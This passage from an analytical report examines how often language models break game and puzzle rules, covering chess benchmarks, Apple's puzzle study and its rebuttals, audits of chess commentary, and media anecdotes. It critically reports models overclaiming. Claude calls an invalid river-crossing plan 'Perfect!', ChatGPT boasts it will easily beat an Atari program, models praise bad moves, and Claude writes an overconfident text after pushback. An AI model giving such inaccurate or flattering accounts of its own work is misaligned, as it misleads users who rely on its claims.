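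The timing of errors has a similar effect. Suppose a model fails on 12% of attempts in the first 20 moves and 48% in the next 20, which would put its retries about as late as those in Game Arena. The two rates still average 30%. But about two-thirds of its games would end in a forfeit, even if attempts within each turn were independent, because long runs of failures become much more likely in the second half.

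There is also some direct evidence that a rejected move can make its own repetition more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight small open models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For each position, Gumaan measured the probability of a particular failing move before the attempt and again after the transcript contained the move and the message rejecting it:

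G = log p(move before) − log p(move after)

G is positive when a rejection makes the failed move less likely, as it should. Across the eight models, G averaged −1.38 per token, so each token of the failed move became about four times as likely. Nearly all of this rise remained when Gumaan replaced the rejection with a neutral "Move received". The rise occurred mostly because the models tended to copy the move's text from the transcript, and the rejection itself made little difference.

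Most of these moves were altered versions of a correct move, so the model would have been unlikely to choose many of them. When a model had been likely to choose the failed move, the rejection lowered that move's probability, but a model that always picked its most probable token still repeated the move 38% of the time. Telling models not to repeat a failed move had no effect. Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript was worse still, because the model then received the same prompt and tended to give the same answer.

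The effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite. The models were far smaller than the ones in Game Arena, and none of the games was chess. So Gumaan's figures show that retries can depend on each other in this way, but they don't measure how strongly they do so for GPT-6 or Claude. XiangqiBench, a Chinese chess test that Gumaan cites, provides weak evidence of the effect in larger models. Rejected moves made up a third of all calls in one version's failed trials, but only about a fifteenth in its successful ones. This clustering could come from copying, hard positions or both.

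Dependence between attempts can also help a model. A reasoning model that learns its move was illegal can then look for a check or a pin it missed, so its second attempt may be more reliable than its first. The only way to tell whether 28% is too high or too low for a given model is to record what happens at each attempt.

### ChessBench's coherence score

Another benchmark, ChessBench, condenses rule-following into one number. (It has no connection with chessbenchllm, despite the name.) Its coherence score is

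coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move

The scores below are second-hand. They come from *ChessBench* (2026), which Anthropic's model Claude wrote in July 2026 and which cites the benchmark's own result pages. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.810, Claude Fable 5 at 0.764 and o3 at 0.716. All of these models now have successors.

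Neither factor can exceed 1, so a score of 0.915 means that each is at least 0.915. At most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's moves were therefore illegal, and at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. If games last 40 moves and errors are independent, the score implies that about 0.2% of moves were illegal and about 8.3% of games contained an illegal move. Nearly all of the shortfall then comes from the share of fully legal games, because one illegal move in 40 is enough to exclude a game from that share but barely lowers the share of legal moves.

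Under those assumptions, reading 0.915 as one illegal move in twelve would overstate the rate of illegal moves by a factor of about 40. The limit covers all games that contain an illegal move, whether or not GPT-5.4 forfeits them, so 0.915 also doesn't mean that it forfeits 8.5% of its games. How many it forfeits depends on what the harness does after an illegal move.

The score counts illegal moves regardless of their cause, so it doesn't support the stronger claim in Claude's text that it is direct evidence that models fail to keep track of the board. Kimi K2 sometimes had the position of every piece right and still got the moves wrong. A model can also track the board correctly but fail to account for a check.

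The way the text was written is another reason for caution. The blogger jonathan (2026) published it on a York University site in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, which explains that Claude at first disputed the claim that language models fall short of a competent human at chess. Claude wrote the confident version after several rounds of pushback. The text gives no data for its statement that people who know the rules have a coherence of about 1.0.

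The models ranked differently on coherence and playing strength. GPT-5.4 ranked first on coherence, meaning it was the least likely to break a rule, but fourth on ChessBench's Elo list with 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro was third on coherence but had a higher Elo of 1149.

### Why the rates cannot share one ranking

Benchmarks differ in how many illegal moves they allow. Game Arena ends a game after four failures on one turn. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which tests models on several games and planning tasks, does so after ten in a row. chessbenchllm allows one retry and treats a second illegal move as a forfeit. Its rules mention FIDE, which counts illegal moves over the whole game, but "one retry" could equally mean one per move.

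The next table applies these rules to three imaginary models, each playing 40 moves with independent attempts. It shows the share of each model's games that would end in a forfeit.

| A game ends after | 1% of attempts illegal | 5% illegal | 30% illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One illegal move | 33% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Two in the whole game | 6% | 61% | nearly 100% |
| Two in a row on one move | 0.4% | 10% | 98% |
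| Four in a row on one move | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 28% |
| Ten in a row on one move | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A model that breaks the rules on 5% of its attempts would forfeit most of its games under one forfeit rule and almost none under another, so readers can learn very little about a model from its forfeit rate without knowing the rule. The choice of rule can also decide who wins. In *ChessArena* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 games when it had no legal-move list, 11 of them by forfeit.

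Strict rules can also inflate a model's share of legal moves, because a game that ends at the first or second illegal move never reaches the later positions where most errors occur. Kimi K2's games against o3 stopped within eight moves, so they provide no evidence about how it plays endgames. Under more lenient rules, it would have played on and made many more illegal moves.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an illegal move. Game Arena's retries include formatting errors, while *LLM Chess* (2025) counts unreadable actions separately. Game Arena accepts ambiguous SAN moves that a stricter program would reject, and chessbenchllm avoids this ambiguity by asking for UCI. The opponents range from a program that plays random moves to other leading models, and a model's error rate depends partly on how well its opponent plays.

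GPT-5.5's results differ widely between two benchmarks. Its ChessBench coherence was 0.890, the second best. On chessbenchllm, between 96.8% and 98.0% of its first attempts were legal, depending on the reasoning setting, over a total of 181 games. If errors were independent and games lasted 40 moves, those rates would give a coherence of only 0.26 to 0.44. Clustered errors could explain part of the gap, and differences in prompts, settings and opponents probably explain the rest. For o3, the same calculation gives 0.72, almost exactly its ChessBench score.

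## Other games and puzzles: is the failure peculiar to chess?

Chess has intricate rules and an awkward notation, so some of the illegal moves in chess tests might be due more to the game than to the models. Puzzles with simpler rules can help settle this. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player may move only one disk at a time, always from the top of a peg, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

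Models also break the rules of the Tower of Hanoi. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a puzzle with seven disks. After 22 correct moves, the model puts disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. It keeps listing moves, and at move 63 its output states that every disk has reached the target peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

### Apple's four puzzles

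Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping forwards. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks.

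The models had no tools and answered each puzzle 25 times at each size. A simulator played through the listed moves and recorded the first one that broke a rule. It accepted any legal route to the goal, even one longer than necessary.

Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and the first forbidden move usually came long before the end.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves needed | First forbidden move |
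|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | typically around 40 to 50 |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | typically around 100 |
| Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | sometimes before 50 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | as early as 4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few larger river crossings in training because they are rare on the web. This resembles the chess results, where illegal moves were most common in unfamiliar positions.

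One of Claude's failures was on the smallest river-crossing puzzle, which has two actor-agent pairs and a boat for two. The prompt included a valid solution to the same puzzle as an example of the answer format. In its reasoning, Claude rejected several safe positions as violations, then chose a plan whose third crossing breaks the rules by leaving an actor with the other actor's agent. It called the plan "Perfect!" and assured the user that it met every requirement.

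Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm in the prompt for Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a method as well as finding one. The Hanoi result is stronger evidence for this, because the Checker Jumping algorithm was a search that tries every move and backtracks, so it gave the models little help in choosing a move.

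### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argues that the models ran out of room or cut their answers short on purpose. At about ten tokens per move, a full Hanoi solution with N disks takes

10 × (2^N − 1) tokens

which is 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. The limit was 64,000, and the models' reasoning counted towards it. The objection therefore holds for 13 disks or more, and Apple's revised paper leaves those sizes out. It doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests that models stopped early, quoting one that did so "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early produces an incomplete list of legal moves, and the simulator found illegal ones.

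Two later studies tested the point directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, and it still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens per Hanoi answer and found that models never reached that limit.

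Lawsen's objection to the river crossings is correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had counted these cases as failures. The revised paper drops them. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This requires almost 200 crossings, but the plan is simple because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, and nobody leaves their agent. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few plans work.

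The failures at three pairs still count, because that puzzle is solvable. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, so these failures came from a weakness in particular models.

Lawsen also claims that Apple penalised models for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. But an answer of "impossible" from a model is poor evidence that a puzzle can't be solved. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) found that o4-mini, without tools, sometimes confidently labelled solvable river crossings "logically impossible".

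Khan and colleagues also object that small errors add up, as they do over a full game of chess. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. This is a fair point about very long solutions, but the same model would complete the eight-disk puzzle about 97% of the time. An error rate of 2% per move would put the first mistake at around move 50, roughly where it occurred with eight disks. It would also spoil almost half of the five-disk solutions:

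1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47

Claude solved nearly all of those, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles got larger. Random word choice doesn't explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with random word choice on.

The last objection is that the models could have solved the puzzles by writing a program. Lawsen asked several for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Most of the answers were right and took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. Reasoning models then solved river crossings and block puzzles that they had previously failed, but they still had notable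 failures on some puzzles.

Writing a program helps a model only if the program's plan is sound. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o4-mini a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and let them use Python. GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and returned an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also flawed, but the model simulated it, found the fault and switched to a plan that worked.

These reruns refute the strong reading of Apple's paper, that the models couldn't solve the puzzles, but not its narrower finding that a model can produce a correct program and still break the rules when it writes out the moves itself. Someone who asks a chatbot for a list of steps, without a tool to run them, may get steps that break the rules in the same way.

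### Where a long plan goes wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) ran a better version of the test in which models receive the method. They gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, a complete strategy for choosing the next move. In one setup, each request gave the model the current position and asked for one move and the resulting position.

In Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step, up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time from 12 checkers a side, as did GPT-5.2 at 15. Different models made errors on largely different steps, so these steps weren't simply the hardest in the puzzle.

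The kind of error also differed between the puzzles. In Hanoi, o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move. In Checker Jumping, it mostly chose a correct move and then wrote down the wrong board, often leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra checker instead. A model can correctly apply the rule for moving and still lose track of the board, which makes its later advice unreliable.

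Asking repeatedly and taking a vote among the answers works when a model's errors are scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, using separate requests and a vote for each step. On the hard steps of Checker Jumping, however, the same wrong answer tends to win the vote, and o4-mini's success rate with voting fell from 76% with 11 checkers a side to 16% with 12.

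*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that exact step-by-step work starts to fail at roughly 19 to 31 steps. This is hard to reconcile, as a general limit, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's river crossings of almost 200 steps. The kind of step seems to matter at least as much as the number. Still, the problem persisted in early 2026, when *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two frontier models failed on long circuit problems without tools. Letting them run code prevented most of the decline.

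In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six fairly recent models on nine puzzles and recorded broken rules separately from incomplete or unreadable answers. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Almost half of Kimi K2 Thinking's attempts ended without a usable answer, so counting every failure as a broken rule would have greatly overstated how often it broke one.

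The validators in such studies can also be faulty. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the opposite colour, but the validator that Utsho and colleagues describe accepts a jump over any checker, so it could pass some illegal solutions.

### Sudoku: the grid and the reasons

Sudoku was the hardest of the nine puzzles. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the easiest level, and no model solved a harder one. A single wrong digit or a badly formatted grid meant failure, so these results don't show how close the models came.

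A model can also fill in a Sudoku grid correctly without giving the reader a usable reason for its digits. *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025) showed this with small, six-by-six Sudokus. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, solved 65% of them. Two people rated its explanations for 20 puzzles on whether they justified the solution, were easy to follow and taught anything about solving Sudokus. The raters found that the explanations often failed to justify moves and misused basic terms. The sample is small and the model is long out of date, so the score is mainly of historical interest.

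Another approach is to let a program supply the reasons. In Hitori, the player shades squares so that no number appears twice unshaded in any row or column. In *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025), a solver worked out each step and its proof, and DeepSeek R1 only put the proof into words. Experts rated 275 of these explanations. The wording was often imprecise for the shortest and most trivial steps, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee a precise explanation.

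### Counting forbidden moves across games

A model can have a low average rate of illegal moves and still break one particular rule often. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested six models on situations from Ludo, a race game played with dice. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat made illegal moves less than 1% of the time, and Qwen-2.5-7B about 40%. Qwen-Plus averaged only 4%. But a piece in Ludo must reach the finish by an exact roll, and when a roll would carry a piece too far, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 43% of the time. In chess, illegal moves are similarly more common when the player is in check.

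Even Qwen-2.5-7B made no illegal moves in three kinds of situation where it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already in play. A model's average therefore depends heavily on which situations the test includes.

The failure also depends on what the model can see. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) found that some models playing Chinese chess often forfeited early when the harness restricted their view of the board.

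*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) covers many more games. It draws on general game playing, a field in which a program receives the rules of a game in a formal language and must work out what they imply. The table shows the share of completely correct answers in one of the paper's tests.

| Game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 85% | 40% | 25% |
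| Checkers with compulsory jumps | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Checkers, small version | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Checkers, tiny version | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Chess | 10% | 25% | 15% |

All three models have successors, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still interesting. A smaller game should leave less to keep track of, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse on the small versions, as one would expect if it relied on its memory of ordinary checkers. GPT-OSS 120B did not do far worse on them, so this isn't a general rule. The scores move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 questions per game, so only the large gaps mean much.

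Counting only completely correct answers is also a harsh standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chess answers scored 0.915 for overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, though only a tenth were completely correct.

### Disguised and invented games

Changing a game's vocabulary tests whether a model depends on familiar wording. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) rewrote block-stacking puzzles as abstract graph problems. Gemini 3 Pro's performance remained high, and its reasoning grew longer in proportion to the number of steps it had to trace. This is good evidence that the model wasn't simply recalling known block puzzles. But the underlying structure was unchanged, so the test can't rule out that the model had learned a method for problems with that structure.

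*Legal Is Not Good* (November 2026) tested two small models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a Ministral with 3 billion, on an invented strategy game that nobody had played before. When the models answered in free text, 98% of their decisions were illegal or malformed, and they won no games. Software that allowed only legal moves removed the invalid decisions, but the models still played worse than a program that chose legal moves at random. The 98% figure doesn't separate broken rules from bad formatting, and it shouldn't be applied to leading models such as GPT-6 or Claude, which are much stronger.

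In an invented game, unlike in chess, the written rules may not match the program that enforces them, so a model could follow the rulebook and still have its move rejected. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which generates new games and their rulebooks, describes a way to find such mismatches. Automatic checks on 50 games flagged 82 possible faults, and replays settled each one. The team found a bug in the software for two games and some unclear wording in the rules. Rerunning those two games, and two others where the wording was most likely to matter, moved no model by more than one rank. The tests included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, but the rankings are based on chips won, which doesn't show how often a model broke an unfamiliar rule.

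## Written chess explanations: audits and reported cases

Someone who wants advice to improve at chess needs reasons as well as moves, and a test that scores only the moves doesn't assess the reasons. Hebbar and colleagues tested models' explanations separately from their choice of moves. They gave each model a position in FEN and a move, and asked it to explain the move as an instructor would to an intermediate player.

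The audit covers 325 pairs of a position and a move. Of these, 75 come from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess*, which comments on every move of its games, and 50 come from annotated games from the 2026 Candidates Tournament. For the other 200, the team used Maia-2, a program that predicts human moves, to find 100 positions where a player rated 2000 had more than a 10% chance of making a mistake. They paired each position with Stockfish's best move and with the mistake that Maia-2 predicted.

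### From a paragraph to single facts

GPT-5.4 first splits each commentary into claims that each make one point about the position. It drops history, gossip about the players and general wisdom, such as the importance of the centre. Each claim has to include all the moves that lead to it, because "White can capture on g6" may be true after one reply and false after another. GPT-5.4 then breaks each claim into sub-claims that each state one fact.

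GPT-5.4 also acts as the judge, but it must call at least one chess tool before it gives a verdict. The tools can identify the piece on a square, list legal moves or the squares a piece attacks, test for pins and blocked files, play out a sequence of moves, and evaluate a move with Stockfish. A claim passes only if all its sub-claims are true and any stated link between them, such as cause and effect, also holds.

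The judge's instructions are lenient towards the commentator. The judge may reject a claim only when a tool's result contradicts it, and it must read chess idiom as a player would. For example, a reply counts as "forced" if the other legal moves are no better, and a "threat" can be any legal move, including one that wins nothing.

### A winning move with false reasons

In one of the positions, Black has a queen on f4 and a rook on g5. White has a king on h1, a bishop on g2 and a queen on e7. Black plays Qh4+, and White's king moves to g1. Black's rook then takes the bishop with check. This also opens the diagonal from h4 to e7, so Black wins White's queen.

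Qh4+ is legal and very strong, regardless of the comment that accompanies it. The table illustrates six of the audit's error types, each with an invented comment on Qh4+.

| Error type | Invented comment on Qh4+ | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal move mentioned | "White can reply Qxh4" | Black's rook on g5 blocks the way |
| Wrong piece on a square | "Black's bishop on b7 joins the attack" | The piece on b7 is a knight |
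| False before-and-after comparison | "Now the rook attacks the bishop on g2" | The rook attacked it before the move too |
| Wrong threat | "The queen now attacks White's queen" | The rook on g5 stands between them |
| False claim of a forced reply | "White has to block with Bh3" | Kg1 is legal, and Bh3 allows checkmate |
| Wrong evaluation | "A mistake that lets White escape" | The move wins a queen |

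Only the last comment would discourage a player from making the move. A player who believed any of the others would still win the queen, but believing the fourth would also leave them with the false idea that a queen can attack through a rook.

Hebbar and colleagues quote two commentaries on Qh4+. One explains how the rook capture wins the queen. The other never mentions the rook capture, though it correctly calls Qh4+ the strongest move and notes that blocking with the bishop allows mate. The team considers its individual claims defensible. An explanation can therefore make only true claims and support the right move, yet leave out the main reason the move is good. To measure such omissions, the team took the main points from expert annotations of the 125 textbook and tournament moves and counted how many of those points each commentary mentioned.

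### How often the reasons were false

The table gives results without chess tools before the slash and with them after it. Hebbar and colleagues tested the two small Qwen models only without tools.

| Model | False sub-claims | Claims entirely true | Expert points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% / 7.5% | 74.3% / 74.1% | 58.2% / 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% / 13.4% | 55.3% / 56.4% | 45.3% / 58.3% |
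| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% / 9.2% | 53.9% / 59.4% | 44.6% / 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% / 14.4% | 40.5% / 57.1% | 30.1% / 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% |

Without tools, GPT-5.4 got more than a fifth of its checkable facts wrong, and nearly half of its claims contained at least one fault. All the models tested now have successors. The test limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, so the error rates would probably be lower with a higher limit.

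The token limit was too low for the Qwen models to use their reasoning modes. In a trial on 50 positions, Qwen3-8B ran out of tokens before writing any commentary in 46 cases, and Qwen3-32B did so in 31. In one of those 31, Qwen3-32B was working out the top row of the board from the FEN text "r2q1rk1". It left out the final empty square, counted seven squares instead of eight, and kept going over the row until it reached the limit. The table therefore reports results for both models with reasoning switched off.

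The open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal continuations. GPT-5.4 and Claude mostly read the starting position correctly, but their lines stopped making sense after several moves. When models could use tools, most of their remaining errors were tactical, such as overlooking a defence or calling a reply forced when it wasn't.

Tools improved single facts much more than whole claims. GPT-5.4's share of false sub-claims fell by more than half, but its share of entirely true claims rose by less than six points. If errors were independent, these figures would fit claims with about 2.5 sub-claims each without tools and 5.4 with them, since

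0.780^2.5 ≈ 0.54 and 0.908^5.4 ≈ 0.59

The models may have used the tools to include more facts in each claim, which gives each claim more ways to be wrong. More of the facts may also have been true, but the commentary wrongly presented one as the reason for another.

### Praise for bad moves

A student also needs to be told when a move is a mistake. Hebbar and colleagues compared the commentaries' assessments with Stockfish's on 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad. They counted 41 as bad because each lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points.

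Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, of which only five were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught six bad ones on average. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better, criticising 40 moves, of which nine were bad. Most of the test's bad moves look natural, since a strong amateur might well play them. The prompt may also have encouraged praise, because asking for an explanation of a move suggests there was a good reason for it. However, users make the same request when they ask a chatbot for the idea behind a move.

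With tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 43 moves and caught all 41 bad ones, while Claude made 45 criticisms and caught 40. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this shows the models can report an engine's verdict, which is easier than judging a move themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 45.0% of the bad moves. No whole number of moves out of 41 gives that percentage (18 is 43.9% and 19 is 46.3%), so Gemini was probably scored on a smaller set. Its low rate of false sub-claims may therefore not be strictly comparable with the other models' rates either. On 225 positions that Gemini and GPT-5.4 shared, Gemini with tools still had the lower rate of false sub-claims, at 7.5% against 9.5%.

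### How well the audit agrees with people

Four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 checked 50 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge 74.5% of the time on average, while pairs of players agreed with each other 73% to 91% of the time. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the judge's rate of disagreement with the players is within the range of human disagreement.

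That is weaker support than it sounds, because the judge had rejected 70% of the claims in the sample, so a player who called every claim false would have agreed with it 70% of the time. The players came fairly close to doing this, agreeing with 83% to 94% of the judge's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. This is partly because the analysis counted "mostly correct" as incorrect, to match the judge's rule of rejecting any claim with a false fact. The judge had accepted only about 15 of the claims, so the second range is very imprecise. Still, it suggests that the true error rates are higher than those in the table.

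The tools clearly help the judge. All four players were highly confident that 29 of the claims were false, and the judge missed 21% of these with tools and 48% without. An older automatic grader, GCC-Eval, gives a language model some engine analysis and a human commentary for comparison, but doesn't check individual claims. Of 264 commentaries in which at least half the sub-claims were false, it rated about 40% as highly relevant.

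GPT-5.4 was judging its own commentary along with other models', so the team repeated part of the audit with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. The order of the models stayed the same, but the rates changed. Gemini found errors in 12.8% of GPT-5.4's sub-claims and 3.2% of its own, whereas GPT-5.4 had found errors in 9.5% and 7.5%, respectively. Some of this apparent favouritism came from GPT-5.4's mistakes as a judge. For example, one commentary claimed that White could not prevent Black's knight from reaching b4. The tool's output correctly showed that the knight could still go there after several white replies, which supported the claim, but GPT-5.4 misread this as evidence against it and rejected the claim.

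The comparison between commentary with and without tools is more reliable than any single error rate because the same judge assessed both. Human checks support the coverage scores more strongly. On 25 commentaries, the judge's scores correlated at 0.73 and 0.75 with two players' counts, which correlated with each other at 0.84. The judge was stricter than both players, so the models probably covered somewhat more of the experts' points than the table shows.

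### Fewer misread boards, more illegal lines

Some false reasons start with misreading the position, and the notation can make this more likely. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared FEN with a plain-text diagram of eight rows of eight characters, with a dot for each empty square. Qwen3-8B had to give the board that would result from a move. Before any chess training, it scored 47.4% with diagrams and 3.9% with FEN, though it also followed the required answer format less often with FEN.

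The team then trained the model on about 5,000 human annotations filtered for accuracy. Some versions first learned to predict the best move, the legal moves and the position after a move. A judge with chess tools checked the commentary on 50 examples. The table shows the share of false sub-claims.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Commentary from FEN | Commentary from diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 56.6% |
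| Commentary only | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Chess tasks in FEN, then commentary | 23.2% | 35.7% |
| Chess tasks in diagrams, then commentary | 36.3% | 27.9% |

With only 50 examples, differences of three or four points could be due to chance, but the drop from the untrained model is large in every row. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the training on commentary itself, which greatly reduced misreadings of the board and tactical errors in both notations.

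The version that had learned the chess tasks and the commentary from diagrams wrote illegal sequences more often than the untrained model, even though its overall error rate was half as high. It also wrote longer continuations, which give a model more chances to lose track of the position, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that it was worse at following a line of a given length. But readers still see more illegal lines, and the more accurate prose around them could make them harder to notice.

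The result fits what Hebbar and colleagues saw in GPT-5.4 and Claude, which also read the board well but made mistakes later in a line of moves. Hebbar's whole team also worked on this study, and the two judging methods are nearly the same, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

### What a single complaint can prove

Audits like these are rare, and most people hear about bad chess advice through anecdotes. Suppose a user complains that an AI chess coach described a queen exchange when the move captured a rook. The complaint is easy to check if it comes with the position, the move and the comment. A queen exchange removes one queen from each side, so counting the pieces before and after shows whether the comment was false.

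The cause of a false comment is harder to establish. A language model may have misread the board, but the app may also have sent it the wrong position, or filled in a stock phrase without using a language model at all. One false comment also doesn't show how common such comments are. If a coach makes 200 factual statements during a game and 1% of them are false, the player will see about two false ones. A coach whose error appears in a screenshot could therefore be much more reliable than any model in the audit.

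### ChatGPT against a 1979 Atari program

In June 2025, many outlets reported that ChatGPT had lost to *Video Chess*, a program for the Atari games console. The story comes from a LinkedIn post by Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, who ran the game in an emulator. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* quotes his account of how the match began. In a conversation about chess and AI, ChatGPT described itself as a strong player that would easily beat a program that looks only one or two moves ahead, and asked Caruso to set up a game.

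The match lasted 90 minutes. According to Caruso, ChatGPT mixed up rooks and bishops, missed pawn forks and kept losing track of the pieces. It blamed the Atari's abstract icons, but it did no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Just Got 'Absolutely Wrecked' at Chess*, which quotes CNET's report of the post. Boing Boing's *chatgpt confidently loses chess match to 1979 atari game* (2025) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly asked to start over before it gave up.

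The boast is the part most relevant to confident advice, because ChatGPT made a prediction that the game could test, and it was badly wrong. Caruso's account is first-hand, and the errors he lists are the kind that Hebbar and colleagues later counted in the weaker models. The change of notation suggests that the icons weren't the only problem, though the earlier mistakes were still in the conversation and may have led to more errors.

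But this was one match, described by one person. Counting the illegal moves, and separating them from the merely weak ones, would require the moves, the prompts and the exact model. Relaying moves by hand in a chat also differs from using a harness, such as Kaggle's, that supplies the correct position every turn. The match can't show how often ChatGPT broke the rules in 2025, let alone how often it does now. The best models on the chessbenchllm leaderboard now make a legal move at the first attempt more than 99% of the time.

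### The Messi advertisement

On 21 October 2026, Rosario3's *Lionel Messi sorprendió con una experiencia que combina tecnología con la pasión* (2026) reported on a video that the footballer Lionel Messi had posted on Instagram. In it, he sits at a chessboard and asks ChatGPT, which he says knows his style, for a good opening step by step. Kommersant's *Лионель Мессии сыграл в шахматы с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the post had 1.7 million likes by the next day and that users were guessing it was a paid promotion. ChessBase's *Messi asks ChatGPT to teach him a chess opening* (2026) calls it an OpenAI advertisement.

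ChatGPT's answer in the film is the "GOAT Horns" (1.e4 a6 2.d4 c6), a pun on Messi's reputation as the greatest of all time. Two days after the post, Singh pointed out in *Messi Asks ChatGPT for an Opening. The Internet Finds a Blunder* that the digital board in the Instagram version had the kings and queens swapped in the starting position on both sides. Queens should start on the d-file and kings on the e-file.

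It isn't clear that a language model set up this chessboard. ChatGPT may have generated it, or the film-makers may have drawn it or added it during editing. Flipping a correct picture from left to right would also swap the kings and queens, so the mistake doesn't show how the board was made. The answer on the screen may also have been scripted. Unless OpenAI or the production team explains how they made the film, the swapped pieces are evidence only of a mistake in an advertisement.

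A program that checked only whether the moves were legal would have approved the whole lesson, because all four moves of the GOAT Horns are ordinary pawn moves that are legal on both the swapped board and the correct one. To catch the error, the program would also have needed to compare the board with the standard starting position. That check takes one line of code, but someone has to think of including it.

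The moves also reveal little about the quality of the advice. ChessBase reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, tried the setup with Black in an online event and won the tournament on tiebreaks. A player of his strength can win with many second-rate openings, so the result is better evidence of his skill than of the quality of the GOAT Horns. No chess program can check the reason for the choice, which was that the opening suits Messi's style.

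## Mathematics: confident proofs, human graders and proof checkers

In mathematics, unlike in chess, a program can check the reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself, if someone writes the reasons in a formal language. Most people who ask a model for a proof get ordinary prose, and a person has to judge whether each step follows.

### Answers, written proofs and checked proofs

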